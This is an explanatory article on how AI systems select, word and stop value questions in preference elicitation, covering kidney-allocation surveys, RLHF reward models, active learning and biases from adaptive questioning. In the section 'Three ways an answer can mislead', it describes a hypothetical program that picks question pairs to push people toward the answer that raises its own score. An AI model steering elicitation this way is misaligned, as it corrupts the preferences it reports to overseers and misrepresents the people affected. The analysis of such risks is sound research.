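# Risks when AI systems choose which value questions to ask humans

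## How an AI system comes to ask people about their values

Preference elicitation means learning what people prefer by asking them questions or offering them choices. Economists, political scientists and market researchers have long used it. Developers of AI systems adopted it because many questions about how a system should behave have no correct answer that a programmer could write down, such as how blunt a chatbot should be with someone who is upset, whether it should take a side on a contested policy, or which of two patients an allocation program should favour. Developers put these questions to respondents, who may be survey participants, paid raters or ordinary users. A value question is one whose answer is used to show what the respondent thinks is good, fair or preferable, rather than what the respondent knows.

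Researchers still write most of the questions used to ask people about their values, but AI systems now do a growing share of the work. Some pick the next question, some phrase it, some choose whom to ask, and some decide when to stop asking. This saves people time, but the systems' choices can alter the answers, and those answers then shape how AI systems treat everyone else.

### Two patients and one kidney

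The standard value question is the pairwise comparison, in which the respondent sees two options and picks one. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an example from a survey on kidney allocation, in which respondents decide which of two patients should get a single kidney. Either patient would gain 25 years of life from it. Patient A has waited five years, has three elderly dependents and works ten hours a week. Patient B has waited one year, has no dependents and works thirty hours a week.

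To learn from a person's answer, a system needs a response model, which is an assumption about how the person's values produce the answer. The usual model starts from a utility, a number representing how much the person values an option. Each patient is a list of features x, a function u turns that list into a number, and the respondent prefers x to x′ exactly when u(x) > u(x′). In the simplest case, u is a weighted sum, with a fixed number of points for each year gained, each year waited and each dependent, and the system looks for weights that reproduce the answers. Keswani and colleagues point out that using this model does not commit anyone to utilitarianism, since the features can include past misbehaviour or anything else a respondent cares about.

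A single answer reveals little about what the respondent values. Suppose the respondent picks patient A. Both patients would gain the same number of years, so the choice gives no information about how the respondent values years of life. Patient A has waited longer and has more dependents, so the answer doesn't show which of those decided the choice. Separating them would take another pair of patients, and someone or something has to choose that pair.

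People also disagree with one another and with themselves, so most systems replace the strict rule with a probability. The common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a positive score p and sets

P(a chosen over b) = p_a / (p_a + p_b).

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how to score patients from people's choices between pairs, using three imaginary patients and 100 respondents per pair. Respondents choose patient a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times, and b over c 58 times. Only the ratios between scores are meaningful, so a's score can be fixed at 1.00. The best fit then gives b a score of 0.57 and c a score of 0.40, which predicts rates of 0.64, 0.71 and 0.59 for the same three comparisons. These predictions are close but not exact because two adjustable scores cannot generally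 reproduce three observed rates.

The same study turned people's answers into an algorithm that acts on them. The researchers first asked 100 people which traits a kidney policy should and should not consider. From the most popular suggestions, they built eight patient profiles that differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (rare or heavy) and general health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). Then 289 other people each judged all 28 possible pairs. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank won 94.0% of their comparisons, and the patient with the opposite traits won 6.4%. The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry scores to these 8,092 choices and built them into a program that matches patients with donors. The program uses the scores only to break ties between solutions that save the same number of people.

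In simulation, the program matched about 61.7% of patient–donor pairs with or without the scores. But with the scores, pairs with the top-ranked profile found a match nearly twice as often as pairs with the bottom-ranked one, whereas the rates had been roughly equal without them. Replacing the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order made very little difference, so in this design the effect came from the ranking. The result shows how a few minutes of input from strangers could affect who gets an organ, though Freedman and colleagues offered it as a proof of concept and did not recommend their weights to any real exchange.

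Pairwise comparison has limits no matter who picks the pairs. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, question two assumptions behind it. The first is that a person's view of a rule is made up of their views of single cases. Someone might accept that dependents count but still object if the rule passed over people without families year after year, and no single pair can reveal that objection. The second is that people can always decide. If waiting time pulls a respondent strongly towards one patient and years of life towards the other, a form with two buttons still forces a choice, which the system may treat as a settled preference. In the paper's simulations, letting respondents report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed.

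### From an answer to a model's behaviour

Language models go through much the same process, with pieces of text in place of patients. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three stages of the method, known as RLHF. Developers first train a language model to respond to requests. They then collect human preferences between the model's responses and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any response by how much people would probably like it. Finally, they have the language model produce many responses, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model serves as the reward function, the rule for scoring outcomes, and training pushes the system to maximise that score.

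The reward model is usually based on Bradley–Terry too, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. In the formula above, e^r replaces p, where r is the score of a response.

Developers ask people to compare responses instead of writing ideal ones mainly because, as Lambert explains, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. But a comparison is only relative. The response a rater picks need not be correct or even decent, only better than the alternative, which usually comes from a machine. Developers get the best results from comparisons between responses by the model they are training, or by a close relative of it, so the model already supplies most of the content of the question even when people choose the topics. Some developers gather all the comparisons before training, while others keep collecting them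 adaptively during training.

After a model's initial training on text, developers now use other methods as well as RLHF, and AI systems supply some of the preference judgments. According to Lambert, the share of judgments that come from AI is not public for the latest models.

People's answers can also become written instructions for an AI system. In August 2025, OpenAI said it had gathered input from more than 1,000 people worldwide, turned it into guidelines and reviewed these internally for possible changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It adopted some changes, deferred others and set aside the rest.

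In *CoVal*, a related project that goes into more detail about people's reasons, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) showed about 1,000 participants from 19 countries up to 20 value-laden requests each. For each request, participants ranked four responses, rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this") and could add their own criteria. The resulting criteria can conflict. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include the Islamic context that helps to explain the practice. The researchers keep one version of the list with all such conflicts and a shorter one with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per request. A language model helps to produce the shorter version, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects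 the dominant views among participants. Scores based on the criteria identified the response that an individual rater preferred a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the criteria miss much of what determines people's preferences.

### The loop, and who controls it

Whatever the subject, elicitation runs as a loop of five steps:

1. Choose a question, for instance which two patients to compare next.
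2. Word it. "Elderly dependents: 3" and "looks after three elderly relatives" describe the same patient.
3. Choose a respondent: a surgeon, a patient on the waiting list, a member of the public.
4. Update on the answer, revising the estimate of how much each feature counts.
5. Stop, or go back to the first step.

Technical accounts of this process tend to be shorter. In Keswani and colleagues' procedure, the system draws a pair, records the response, refits the model and repeats these steps a fixed number of times. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) describes a cycle of question design, response and estimation. Neither includes a step for wording the question or choosing the respondent, presumably because both treat these as settled before the loop begins.

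In the 2020 kidney survey, the researchers made nearly every decision, and the computer only did the arithmetic of the fourth step. The researchers recruited participants through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked every participant about every possible pair, in random order, using one fixed template to describe each patient, and stopped when the pairs ran out.

AI systems first took over choosing the next question, through active learning, in which the system picks each question based on the answers so far. Later, they also began deciding when to stop. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) built a system that estimates a person's values from a few survey answers and then adjusts a language model to match. It picks the remaining question with the highest expected information gain for predicting other answers, and it stops when that expected gain is too low. On questions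 from the World Values Survey, a large international study of social attitudes, it stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the improvement in prediction that the full set of answers gave. The answers came from existing survey records and the researchers had fixed the wording, so this is evidence only about choosing questions and deciding when to stop.

An AI system can also choose whom to ask. In *Whom to Query for What*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) used existing opinion data to test a system that selects both the next question and the small group of people who will get it. The system then predicts the answers of those it did not ask and uses those predictions to choose the next question. In the kidney case, such a system might ask forty people about dependents and estimate the views of four hundred.

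AI systems took over the wording of questions last, because doing it well required language models. An AI interviewer is a language model that conducts an interview and writes at least some of its own questions. Anthropic (2025) had its model Claude interview 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each about AI in their work. Claude drafted the questions from a research goal, staff reviewed and edited the plan, and Claude then adapted its questions to each person during the interview. The company followed this with 80,508 interviews for *What 81,000 people want from AI*. It has said that such conversations can help improve Claude's character and training, and its terms for interview sessions since late March 2026 allow it to use responses for research and improvements. One version of a model may therefore ask questions whose answers help shape the next version.

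None of these systems controls all five steps. People wrote the statements that Xu and colleagues used and recruited the professionals for Anthropic's study. But a machine now performs each step in at least one system, and no technical barrier prevents a developer from combining them.

Ordinary assistants come close to that combination on a small scale. When someone asks for help choosing a care home and the assistant replies by asking whether cost or distance from family matters more, the assistant has decided to ask, picked the question and worded it, and it will also decide when to stop. Most assistants currently do this rarely. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) notes that they tend to answer straight away and fill the gaps with assumptions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested AI agents that operate a computer for simulated users. In its information-seeking tasks, where users often left requirements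 unsaid, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model did so in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions that all the models asked across the benchmark, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and the rest concerned no requirement at all. Many of the questions were factual, such as which year the user meant, so the results are more informative about how often assistants ask than about values.

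People seem to like it when assistants ask questions. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who were asked clarifying questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and made fewer preference-related requests afterwards. *Is That Clear?* interprets the drop in requests as a sign that the questions had dealt with those preferences early. Participants also engaged with the answer and relied on it differently, and the paper raises the possibility that people are less inclined to inspect the result when an assistant takes the initiative. The assistant may have trouble telling a satisfied user from one who has stopped checking.

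### Three ways an answer can mislead

Some errors are statistical and unintended. A respondent might consider dependents only when two patients would gain about the same number of years of life. A system that can represent only weighted sums will give dependents the same weight in every case, and so will misjudge this person whenever the years differ. The error comes from the hypothesis class, the set of value systems the learner can represent. Keswani and colleagues simulated this kind of mismatch, using respondents who followed a small decision tree and a learner limited to weighted sums. Even well-chosen questions could lead such a learner only to the closest weighted sum, which would still misrepresent the respondent's values.

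Wording and conversation can influence the respondent directly. If the form gives only the number of Patient A's dependents, but the interviewer writes that A "looks after three frail parents and grandparents", more people may choose A even though their views on how much dependents should count haven't changed. A language model that has picked up a sympathetic style will write such sentences by habit, even if no one planned it. A model's habits can also affect which topics it asks about. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) studied in simulation how models' differing preferences about what is worth finding out shape a sequence of questions.

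Steering is different because the system benefits from a particular answer. Suppose a hospital's program scores higher when its transplants add more years of life, and it also chooses the questions it uses to learn what the public wants. It could offer only pairs in which the patient with more years to gain has also waited longer and has more dependents. Respondents would consistently choose that patient, whether because of the years, the wait or the dependents, and the program could conclude that the public puts years of life first, even though every answer was sincere and each question was fair on its own. Theorists call learning riggable when the system's actions can shift, on average, what it concludes people want.

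Bias from the model, the wording or the selection of pairs can produce the same record, a long list of choices that seems to favour years of life. Asking more people would narrow the margin of error but would not remove the bias unless its source also changed.

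## How choosing questions saves human effort

Each participant in the 2020 kidney survey judged all 28 pairs of patient profiles, and many of those answers were redundant. Someone who prefers profile a to b and b to c will normally prefer a to c, so asking about a and c adds little. If respondents never contradict themselves, 16 comparisons are always enough to rank the eight profiles, as long as each new pair is chosen based on the earlier answers. With 100 profiles there are 4,950 possible pairs, but an ordinary sorting procedure needs fewer than 600 comparisons.

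Elicitation is usually limited most by people's time. Respondents get tired and drop out, and some groups, such as transplant surgeons, may be small. The best next question also differs from person to person and must be recalculated after every answer, which a researcher with a printed questionnaire can't do. Nobody will answer 4,950 questions about kidneys, so for a problem of that size, a system that picks its own questions may be the only way to learn one person's values in any detail.

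### What makes a question informative

Active learning needs a way to compare questions before anyone has answered them. The usual measure is information gain, which Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, wrote in a form that is easy to calculate:

gain(q) = H[y | q, D] − average over θ of H[y | q, θ]

Here q is a question, y is the answer to it, and D is the set of answers so far. Each θ is a value hypothesis, meaning one complete guess about what the respondent cares about, such as one set of weights for years of life, waiting time and dependents. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a choice between two options, one of which has probability p, it equals

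h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A 50:50 choice has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90:10 choice has 0.47 bits, and a certain answer has none.

H[y | q, D] is the system's total uncertainty about the answer, given the respondent's earlier answers. H[y | q, θ] is the uncertainty that would remain even if θ, a hypothesis about the respondent's values, were known to be correct, because people with settled values still answer inconsistently. The formula averages this noise over all the hypotheses, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Subtracting that average from the total leaves the uncertainty about the respondent's values, which is the only part an answer can reduce. A question is most informative when the hypotheses make confident but conflicting predictions about the answer.

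The subtraction is needed because the system may learn nothing by asking about a pair that it expects the person to find equally good. Suppose two patients are so alike that every hypothesis predicts a 50:50 choice. The total uncertainty and the noise are both 1 bit, so the gain is zero. Now suppose half the hypotheses give patient A a 90% chance of being chosen and the other half give patient B a 90% chance. The overall prediction is again 50:50, but the noise is only 0.47 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

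Houlsby and colleagues describe how methods that ignore noise in the answers can keep choosing the questions with the most random answers. Ignoring this noise is harmless if all questions are equally noisy, but in the Bradley–Terry model, answers are noisiest when two options have the same score.

Most systems look only one question ahead. Finding the best full set of questions in advance is computationally intractable in general, but Houlsby and colleagues cite earlier results showing that picking the best next question each time can work nearly as well.

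### Finding one of sixteen levels

Suppose a system is meant to learn how a respondent weighs waiting time against added life. The respondent might value an extra year on the waiting list the same as 1 month of added life, 2 months, or any whole number up to 16, and at the start all 16 values are equally likely. In each question, the respondent chooses between patient A, who has waited a year longer, and patient B, who would gain more life. If B would gain 8½ months more, a respondent who picks A must value the year at 9 months or more, and one who picks B must value it at 8 months or less.

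There are 15 such comparisons, one for each gap between neighbouring levels. If the respondent never makes a mistake, the number of questions depends on how the system picks them:

| How the system picks the next comparison | Average number of questions |
|---|---|
| Halve the remaining levels each time | 4 |
| Pick at random, but only among comparisons whose answer is still open | 4.8 |
| Start at the lowest level and work upward | 8.4 |
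| Pick at random without regard to earlier answers | 10.3 |

Halving cuts the possible levels from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. Each question provides exactly 1 bit, so four questions provide the log₂ 16 = 4 bits needed to identify one of 16 equally likely levels. A system that works upward first asks whether the respondent is at level 1. The answer is no 15 times out of 16, so the question provides only 0.34 bits on average. The system needs one question for a respondent at level 1, two for level 2, and so on up to 15 for both level 15 and level 16, for an average of (1 + 2 + … + 15 + 15) / 16 = 8.4. With 1,024 levels, halving takes 10 questions and working upward takes more than 500 on average.

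Most of the saving comes from avoiding useless questions. When comparisons are chosen at random, skipping those whose answers already follow from earlier ones lowers the average from 10.3 to 4.8. Choosing the best of the remaining comparisons lowers it only a little further, to 4. If nearly every available question is useful, a random choice will be hard to beat, which may help to explain some disappointing results in the training of language models.

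Real respondents sometimes answer wrongly. If one answer in ten is wrong, even the best question provides only 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, so finding the level takes at least about 4 / 0.53 ≈ 7.5 questions. The system needs the extra questions to check answers. If it asked the four halving questions once each and trusted the answers, it would get all four right only 66% of the time and put about a third of respondents at the wrong level. The calculation also assumes that the respondent is at one of the 16 levels and that the error rate is correct. Active learning can lose its advantage in simulations where assumptions like these fail.

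### Language models that write the questions

Information gain ranks questions, but something else has to supply the questions and the list of features first. A short list may be enough for kidney allocation. It is harder to list in advance everything that might matter to someone judging when stealing is acceptable.

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose the questions. Their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), gives the model a description of the task and the conversation so far, and instructs it to write a question that is informative but easy to answer. The model then uses the transcript to predict the person's judgments on new cases. The researchers tried three kinds of question: invented examples for the person to judge, yes-or-no questions, and open-ended ones. In each case, the model writes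 the questions without explicitly calculating information gain.

The researchers registered their experimental plan in advance and recruited 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of task and method. Each participant spent up to five minutes on elicitation and then judged a set of test cases. There were three tasks:

- **Recommending articles:** participants rated 16 newspaper and magazine articles.
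- **Moral reasoning:** participants judged whether it was acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in 28 scenarios, for example when the thief was hungry or the bread had previously been stolen from them.
- **Checking email addresses:** participants said which of 54 addresses were well formed.

For comparison, some participants spent the five minutes writing a description of their preferences instead. In the article task, others labelled articles from a large collection, which the system chose either at random or through active learning. Li and colleagues scored each method by the probability that the model (GPT-4) gave to the participant's actual answers, and gave more credit to methods that improved the predictions early.

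Open-ended questions did better than all the alternatives in the tasks about articles and email addresses. In the moral reasoning task, which was about stealing bread, they did about as well as the paragraph that participants wrote themselves. That result matters here because the moral reasoning task is the only one of the three that concerns right and wrong, while the email task mostly tests what people believe about a technical standard. But the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for open-ended questions.

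The benefit in effort was more consistent. Participants generally found answering the model's questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so. They also said the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. About the same proportion of participants approved of each test case whether they had talked to the model or written alone, so there was no clear sign that the questions had changed their views.

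In a smaller exploratory test where a model played the user, Li and colleagues found no significant difference between choosing examples at random, by uncertainty or for diversity. GATE's advantage over labelling articles may therefore come more from the kind of question than from how examples are selected, since one open-ended answer about hobbies can give more information than several thumbs up or down.

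Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) argued in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* that a prompted model often fails to ask useful questions, whereas methods that calculate information gain need someone to define the features first. Their system, OPEN, combines the two approaches. A language model lists ten features of the domain, such as whether an article is about science, and ranks them by importance. A statistical model then keeps a set of imagined users, each with different weights for the ten features, and looks for the pair of options with the highest expected information gain. The language model turns that pair into an ordinary question with two example articles. After each answer, imagined users who would probably have chosen the same option count for more.

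With about 40 people per condition, OPEN predicted readers' choices between news articles better than earlier methods that used only a language model or only the calculation. Both OPEN and the main GATE experiments used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so their results are better evidence that the approach works than of how large the benefit would be today. In OPEN, the language model also chooses the ten features, so if a reader cares most about something that isn't on the list, no choice of pairs will reveal it.

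### How much the answers add

Asking is only worthwhile if the answers improve on what a system could have guessed or read in the person's own instructions. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared instructions with choices in an experiment. Their 267 participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, with real money at stake. They later made 13 new choices themselves. An agent that saw only the earlier choices matched 74% of the new ones, one that saw only the written instructions matched 71%, and one with no information about the person matched 65%.

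The researchers had fixed the questions in advance, but they also varied how many of the earlier choices the agent saw. Two choices could match the written instructions, depending on which two. Choices between gambles of similar value worked, and so did choices from a set that tests for well-known inconsistencies in how people handle risk. Two easy choices, in which one gamble was plainly better, only brought the agent to 68%. Information gain explains the difference, since almost everyone answers the easy questions the same way.

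Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap between choices and instructions to people's difficulty putting preferences into words. When a language model wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, the match rose to 73%. Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56% delegated to the agent that predicted them better, which is not reliably different from chance. These results are some reason to let a system decide how to ask, although preferences about gambles are simpler than most moral views.

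A longer conversation helped much less. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten core questions about areas of the person's psychology, then three to five follow-up questions that depended on the answers. The participants then responded to 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, and another model, GPT-5, tried to predict their responses from the transcript. It scored 40.0%, compared with 39.2% when it had no information about the person and 40.7% for guessing the most common answer among the other participants.

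The study also directly compared adaptive follow-up questions with fixed ones. A group of 26 participants answered both their adaptive follow-ups and four fixed questions that were the same for everyone. Predictions from the core interview plus adaptive follow-ups scored 40.2%, against 39.4% with the fixed ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.8 to +4.2 percentage points, so either kind could still have a small advantage. The comparison is not perfectly balanced, because participants answered the fixed questions after the dilemmas and gave somewhat shorter answers. Su and colleagues also cite a preregistered marketing study in which adaptive interviews did no better than fixed questionnaires.

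The hour of conversation seems to have added so little because the transcripts often lacked the relevant information. A second AI model checked the wrong predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas, and in 85% of them it found nothing in the transcript that separated the person's choice from the other options. Adding the adaptive follow-ups did help the model identify people's self-reported personality type, raising its success rate from 33% to 54%. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews bring out traits rather than the rules people use to make decisions.

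The interviewer was reducing uncertainty about the wrong θ in the formula. It was told to follow up on whatever was unclear, inconsistent, emotional or characteristic, which may have no bearing on a particular dilemma. Houlsby and colleagues give a version of information gain that counts only what an answer reveals about the quantities of interest. The survey system by Xu and colleagues, which needed few questions, also had a defined target, the person's other answers. An adaptive interviewer probably needs a similarly specific target to benefit much from choosing its own questions.

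### When guessing is cheaper than asking

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study how many questions an assistant should ask before it starts guessing. In their model, a user has n yes-or-no preferences about a task, such as which activities to include in a holiday. There are two groups of users with opposite tastes, and each user departs from their group's taste on any one item with probability p. The system asks about k items and guesses the rest. The user's benefit is

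U = n − k − B,

where B is the number of wrong guesses. Each question therefore costs the user as much as one wrong guess.

With ten items, p = 0.1 and groups of equal size, a system that asks nothing gets five items right on average, for a benefit of 5. Asking one question usually reveals the group, after which the system guesses each of the other nine items correctly 82% of the time and the benefit rises to 7.4. A second question lowers the benefit to 6.6 because the effort of answering it outweighs the accuracy it adds, so asking one question is best.

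Now suppose 90% of users belong to one group. Guessing the majority's taste on every item gives an average benefit of 8.2, and asking one question lowers it to 7.4, so the system does best on average by asking nothing. It then guesses right on nine items out of ten for users in the majority and one out of ten for those in the minority.

A system that minimises questions for the average user can calculate correctly and still serve people with unusual preferences badly, which seriously limits the case for saving effort. Park and colleagues therefore also considered objectives that give extra weight to users who do worse, and tested them on the sushi preferences of 5,000 people. The system had to work out which of ten kinds of sushi were in a person's top two, and each question counted as 0.3 of a wrong guess. Asking four questions was best when only the average mattered, nine with a moderately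 strong aversion to inequality, and all ten with a stronger one.

Greater concern for fairness can also reduce the number of questions a system should ask. In the theoretical model, where a question is as bad for the user as a wrong guess, an extreme focus on the worst-off user brings the best number of questions back down to zero. This result depends heavily on how much people mind being asked, and the model assumes that everyone minds equally. It also assumes that the system knows exactly how preferences vary across the population, which is a strong assumption for the groups it hears from least.

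### Savings in preference training

Preference training for language models can use hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so developers have a strong reason to want fewer questions. The system usually takes a user's request as given and chooses which two responses to show the rater. Recent measurements of how much human effort this saves range from a very large amount to none.

The largest comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model and updated it continually as preference labels arrived. For each request, the model writes sixteen responses. One hundred small networks then predict which response in each pair the rater would prefer, and the system asks about the pair on which their predictions vary most. This closely follows the idea behind information gain. In one example, where the request is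 to classify the sentiment of a comment about drinking water, the least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched conventional training on 200,000. Choosing questions accounts for only part of this tenfold saving. Conventional training in this comparison collected all its labels from the original model, and a version that updated continually but picked pairs at random also did much better than conventional training. Asghari and colleagues expect the saving to reach a thousandfold at a million labels, but this figure extrapolates well beyond their data. They put the gains in earlier work on active selection at two to five times.

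*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for picking pairs of responses with random selection, using responses from 30 different models. With the best rules, a model trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs outperformed one trained on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full set without active selection.

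The winning rules selected pairs in which one response was likely to be much better than the other, rather than the most uncertain pairs. A rater's answer is often easy to predict when one response is much better. A rule that selected pairs only for uncertainty did worse than random selection when the researchers trained a language model on the results, improving its average benchmark score by 0.016 compared with 0.046 for random pairs. Another rule, which needed no labels, always paired a response from a large model with one from a small model and treated the large model's as better. It improved the score by 0.137, slightly more than the best active rule, but did poorly for reward models and with other training methods. Still, its success suggests that much of the saving came from giving the model clear examples of good and bad responses, which can happen without learning anything new about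 what people value.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent saving. The researchers trained four models with up to seven billion parameters on preferences about harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, using pairs of responses generated by the model being trained. Actively selecting pairs gave little or no improvement over choosing them at random, and each round of selecting and training took about 20 times as long. Active selection did help to stabilise one small model, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs. The researchers tested only one selection rule, and larger models might behave differently.

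Their explanation is that the model's own responses already make informative pairs, so a random choice is good enough. This fits the example with sixteen levels, where random selection came close to the optimum once the useless questions were gone. It may also explain part of the difference from the *ActiveUltraFeedback* results. A selection rule can improve on random choice much more when the responses come from 30 models of very different quality than when they are several attempts by one model.

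All three studies used AI systems in place of human raters, so they measured how many labels were saved, not how much human time. Selecting questions may not be worthwhile with an AI judge, because its labels are cheap and a twentyfold increase in running time can easily cost more than the labels it saves. If transplant surgeons answered instead, the computing cost would hardly matter. But surgeons may also answer less consistently than an AI judge, and every inconsistent answer lowers the information gain of the next question.

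## How choosing questions by earlier answers can distort the result

A careless answer can do more damage in an adaptive survey than in a fixed one because it can also change which questions the respondent sees next. One slip may therefore affect the rest of the interview, even when the wording is neutral and the system gains nothing from any particular answer.

### Adaptive questions against random ones

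Keswani and colleagues compared two active learning methods with random questions, using 50 simulated respondents in each test. Each respondent answered 5 to 50 comparisons between patients described by 3 to 15 features. One active method always picks the pair that its current estimate puts closest to a tie. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks a range of possible feature weights and picks the pair with the highest information gain. The researchers fitted a weighted sum to the answers from each method and checked how well it predicted the respondent's choices in 1,000 new pairs.

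Both active methods beat random questions when respondents had fixed weights and answered consistently. The researchers then made the respondents change their minds partway through. Some narrowed their attention to a single feature, some went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to completely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered. For example, when respondents narrowed to their most important feature after 10 comparisons, it was outperforming random questions again within another 10 comparisons. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the test, and sometimes did worse. An active method keeps choosing questions to refine weights that the respondent has abandoned, while random questions remain as useful as they were before the change.

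In the second set of tests, the learner had the wrong hypothesis class. With the decision-tree respondents described earlier, the Bayesian method had a slight advantage after 30 comparisons when there were many features. With few features, both active methods did as well as random questions or worse. Active learning did better when respondents used a weighted sum with a few interactions, such as giving dependents more weight when the patient is young.

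Keswani and colleagues also tried two kinds of noise. In the first, the respondent's weights stay the same but each answer includes a random error, so mistakes are most common when two patients are nearly tied. The Bayesian method kept its lead even when this noise was strong, while the method that looks for ties gradually lost its lead. In the second, the weights vary from one question to the next, and active learning had almost no advantage at any level of noise.

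These simulations are stronger evidence against relying on active learning to reduce the number of questions than against using it. In most of the unfavourable cases, it performed about as well as choosing questions at random. It did clearly worse mainly when respondents had many features to consider and changed their minds late.

However, two methods with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. The respondent from the earlier example pays attention to dependents only when two patients would gain about the same number of years. This person's close calls mostly involve patients who would gain similar numbers of years, so a method that looks for close calls will ask mainly about those pairs. Dependents then decide most of the answers, and the fitted sum gives them a large weight. Random pairs usually differ by more years, so with random questions the same respondent would seem to care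 mostly about years. Neither sum describes the person correctly, and the rule for choosing questions determines which error the system makes.

### How often people change their answers

The simulations were based partly on a study of real people. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants to choose which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants made 60 of these decisions a day, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs of patients, with the patients and their features in a different order. The researchers ran two versions of the study and analysed only the participants who had given at least 300 answers, 19 in one version and 52 in the other.

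Three of the six pairs were easy, and people gave their usual answer to them about 99% of the time. The other three were meant to be controversial. In one of these, patient A would gain 10 years, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work. Participants chose A 53% of the time, and individuals departed from their own usual choice 14% of the time. For controversial pairs, this rate is around 10–18% in the paper's abstract, while the averages in its detailed results are 12–14% for the larger study and 5–10% for the smaller one. All but 5 of the 52 people in the larger study changed their answer to at least one repeated pair.

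People don't seem to change their answers out of haste. For the pair above, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. They also changed their answers more often when the weights that best fitted all their choices gave the two patients similar values. This is a problem for active learning because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the difficult pairs are also the most informative about where a person's preference flips. A method that looks for such pairs therefore asks most of its questions where people are least consistent.

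The Bayesian method copes much better with occasional slips than with shifting weights, so it would help to know which kind of noise this is. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, and models of two different people agreed about 74% of the time. The researchers also simulated respondents who followed a fixed list of rules without slipping, and their models agreed 88% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But real people's slips would also make the models disagree, so we can't tell from this study how much their weights shift.

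The participants had no personal stake in the decisions, and surgeons or patients might be more consistent, or less.

### How looking for a close call selects for errors

Almost twenty years earlier, market researchers noticed a subtler problem in conjoint analysis, a method for estimating how much each feature of a product is worth to a buyer. One widely used version is Sawtooth Software's Adaptive Conjoint Analysis. After each answer, it picks two products that it estimates the respondent values about equally, and asks how strongly they prefer one to the other. The rationale is that people learn little about themselves, and reveal little, by answering obvious questions. Hauser and Toubia (2005) argued in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* that choosing questions this way makes the estimates systematically wrong, even if respondents' errors average out to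 zero.

Suppose that a patient's having dependents is worth 30 points to a respondent and a patient's long wait is worth 20. Each answer the respondent gives is 20 points too high or 20 points too low, with equal probability.

1. The system asks how much more the respondent values dependents than a long wait. The true difference is 10, so the answer is either +30 or −10.
2. The system looks for the most balanced question to ask next. This means asking about whichever consideration now seems less valuable, by comparing a patient who has it with one who has neither. After +30 it asks about the wait, and after −10 it asks about dependents.
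3. The second answer is correct on average, and the system works out the other value from the first answer. After +30, it puts the wait at 20 on average and dependents at 20 + 30 = 50. After −10, it puts dependents at 30 on average and the wait at 30 + 10 = 40.

Across both cases, dependents average 40 points instead of 30, and the wait averages 30 instead of 20. If the system had always asked about the wait second, the averages would have been correct. The bias arises because the system directly checks the value that the first error made look smaller and leaves the inflated one unchecked.

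The proof for any two features is in the technical appendix to *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*. If w₁ is the larger true value, w₂ the smaller one and e the error in the first answer, both estimates are too high on average by

P(e ≥ w₂ − w₁) × E[e | e ≥ w₂ − w₁].

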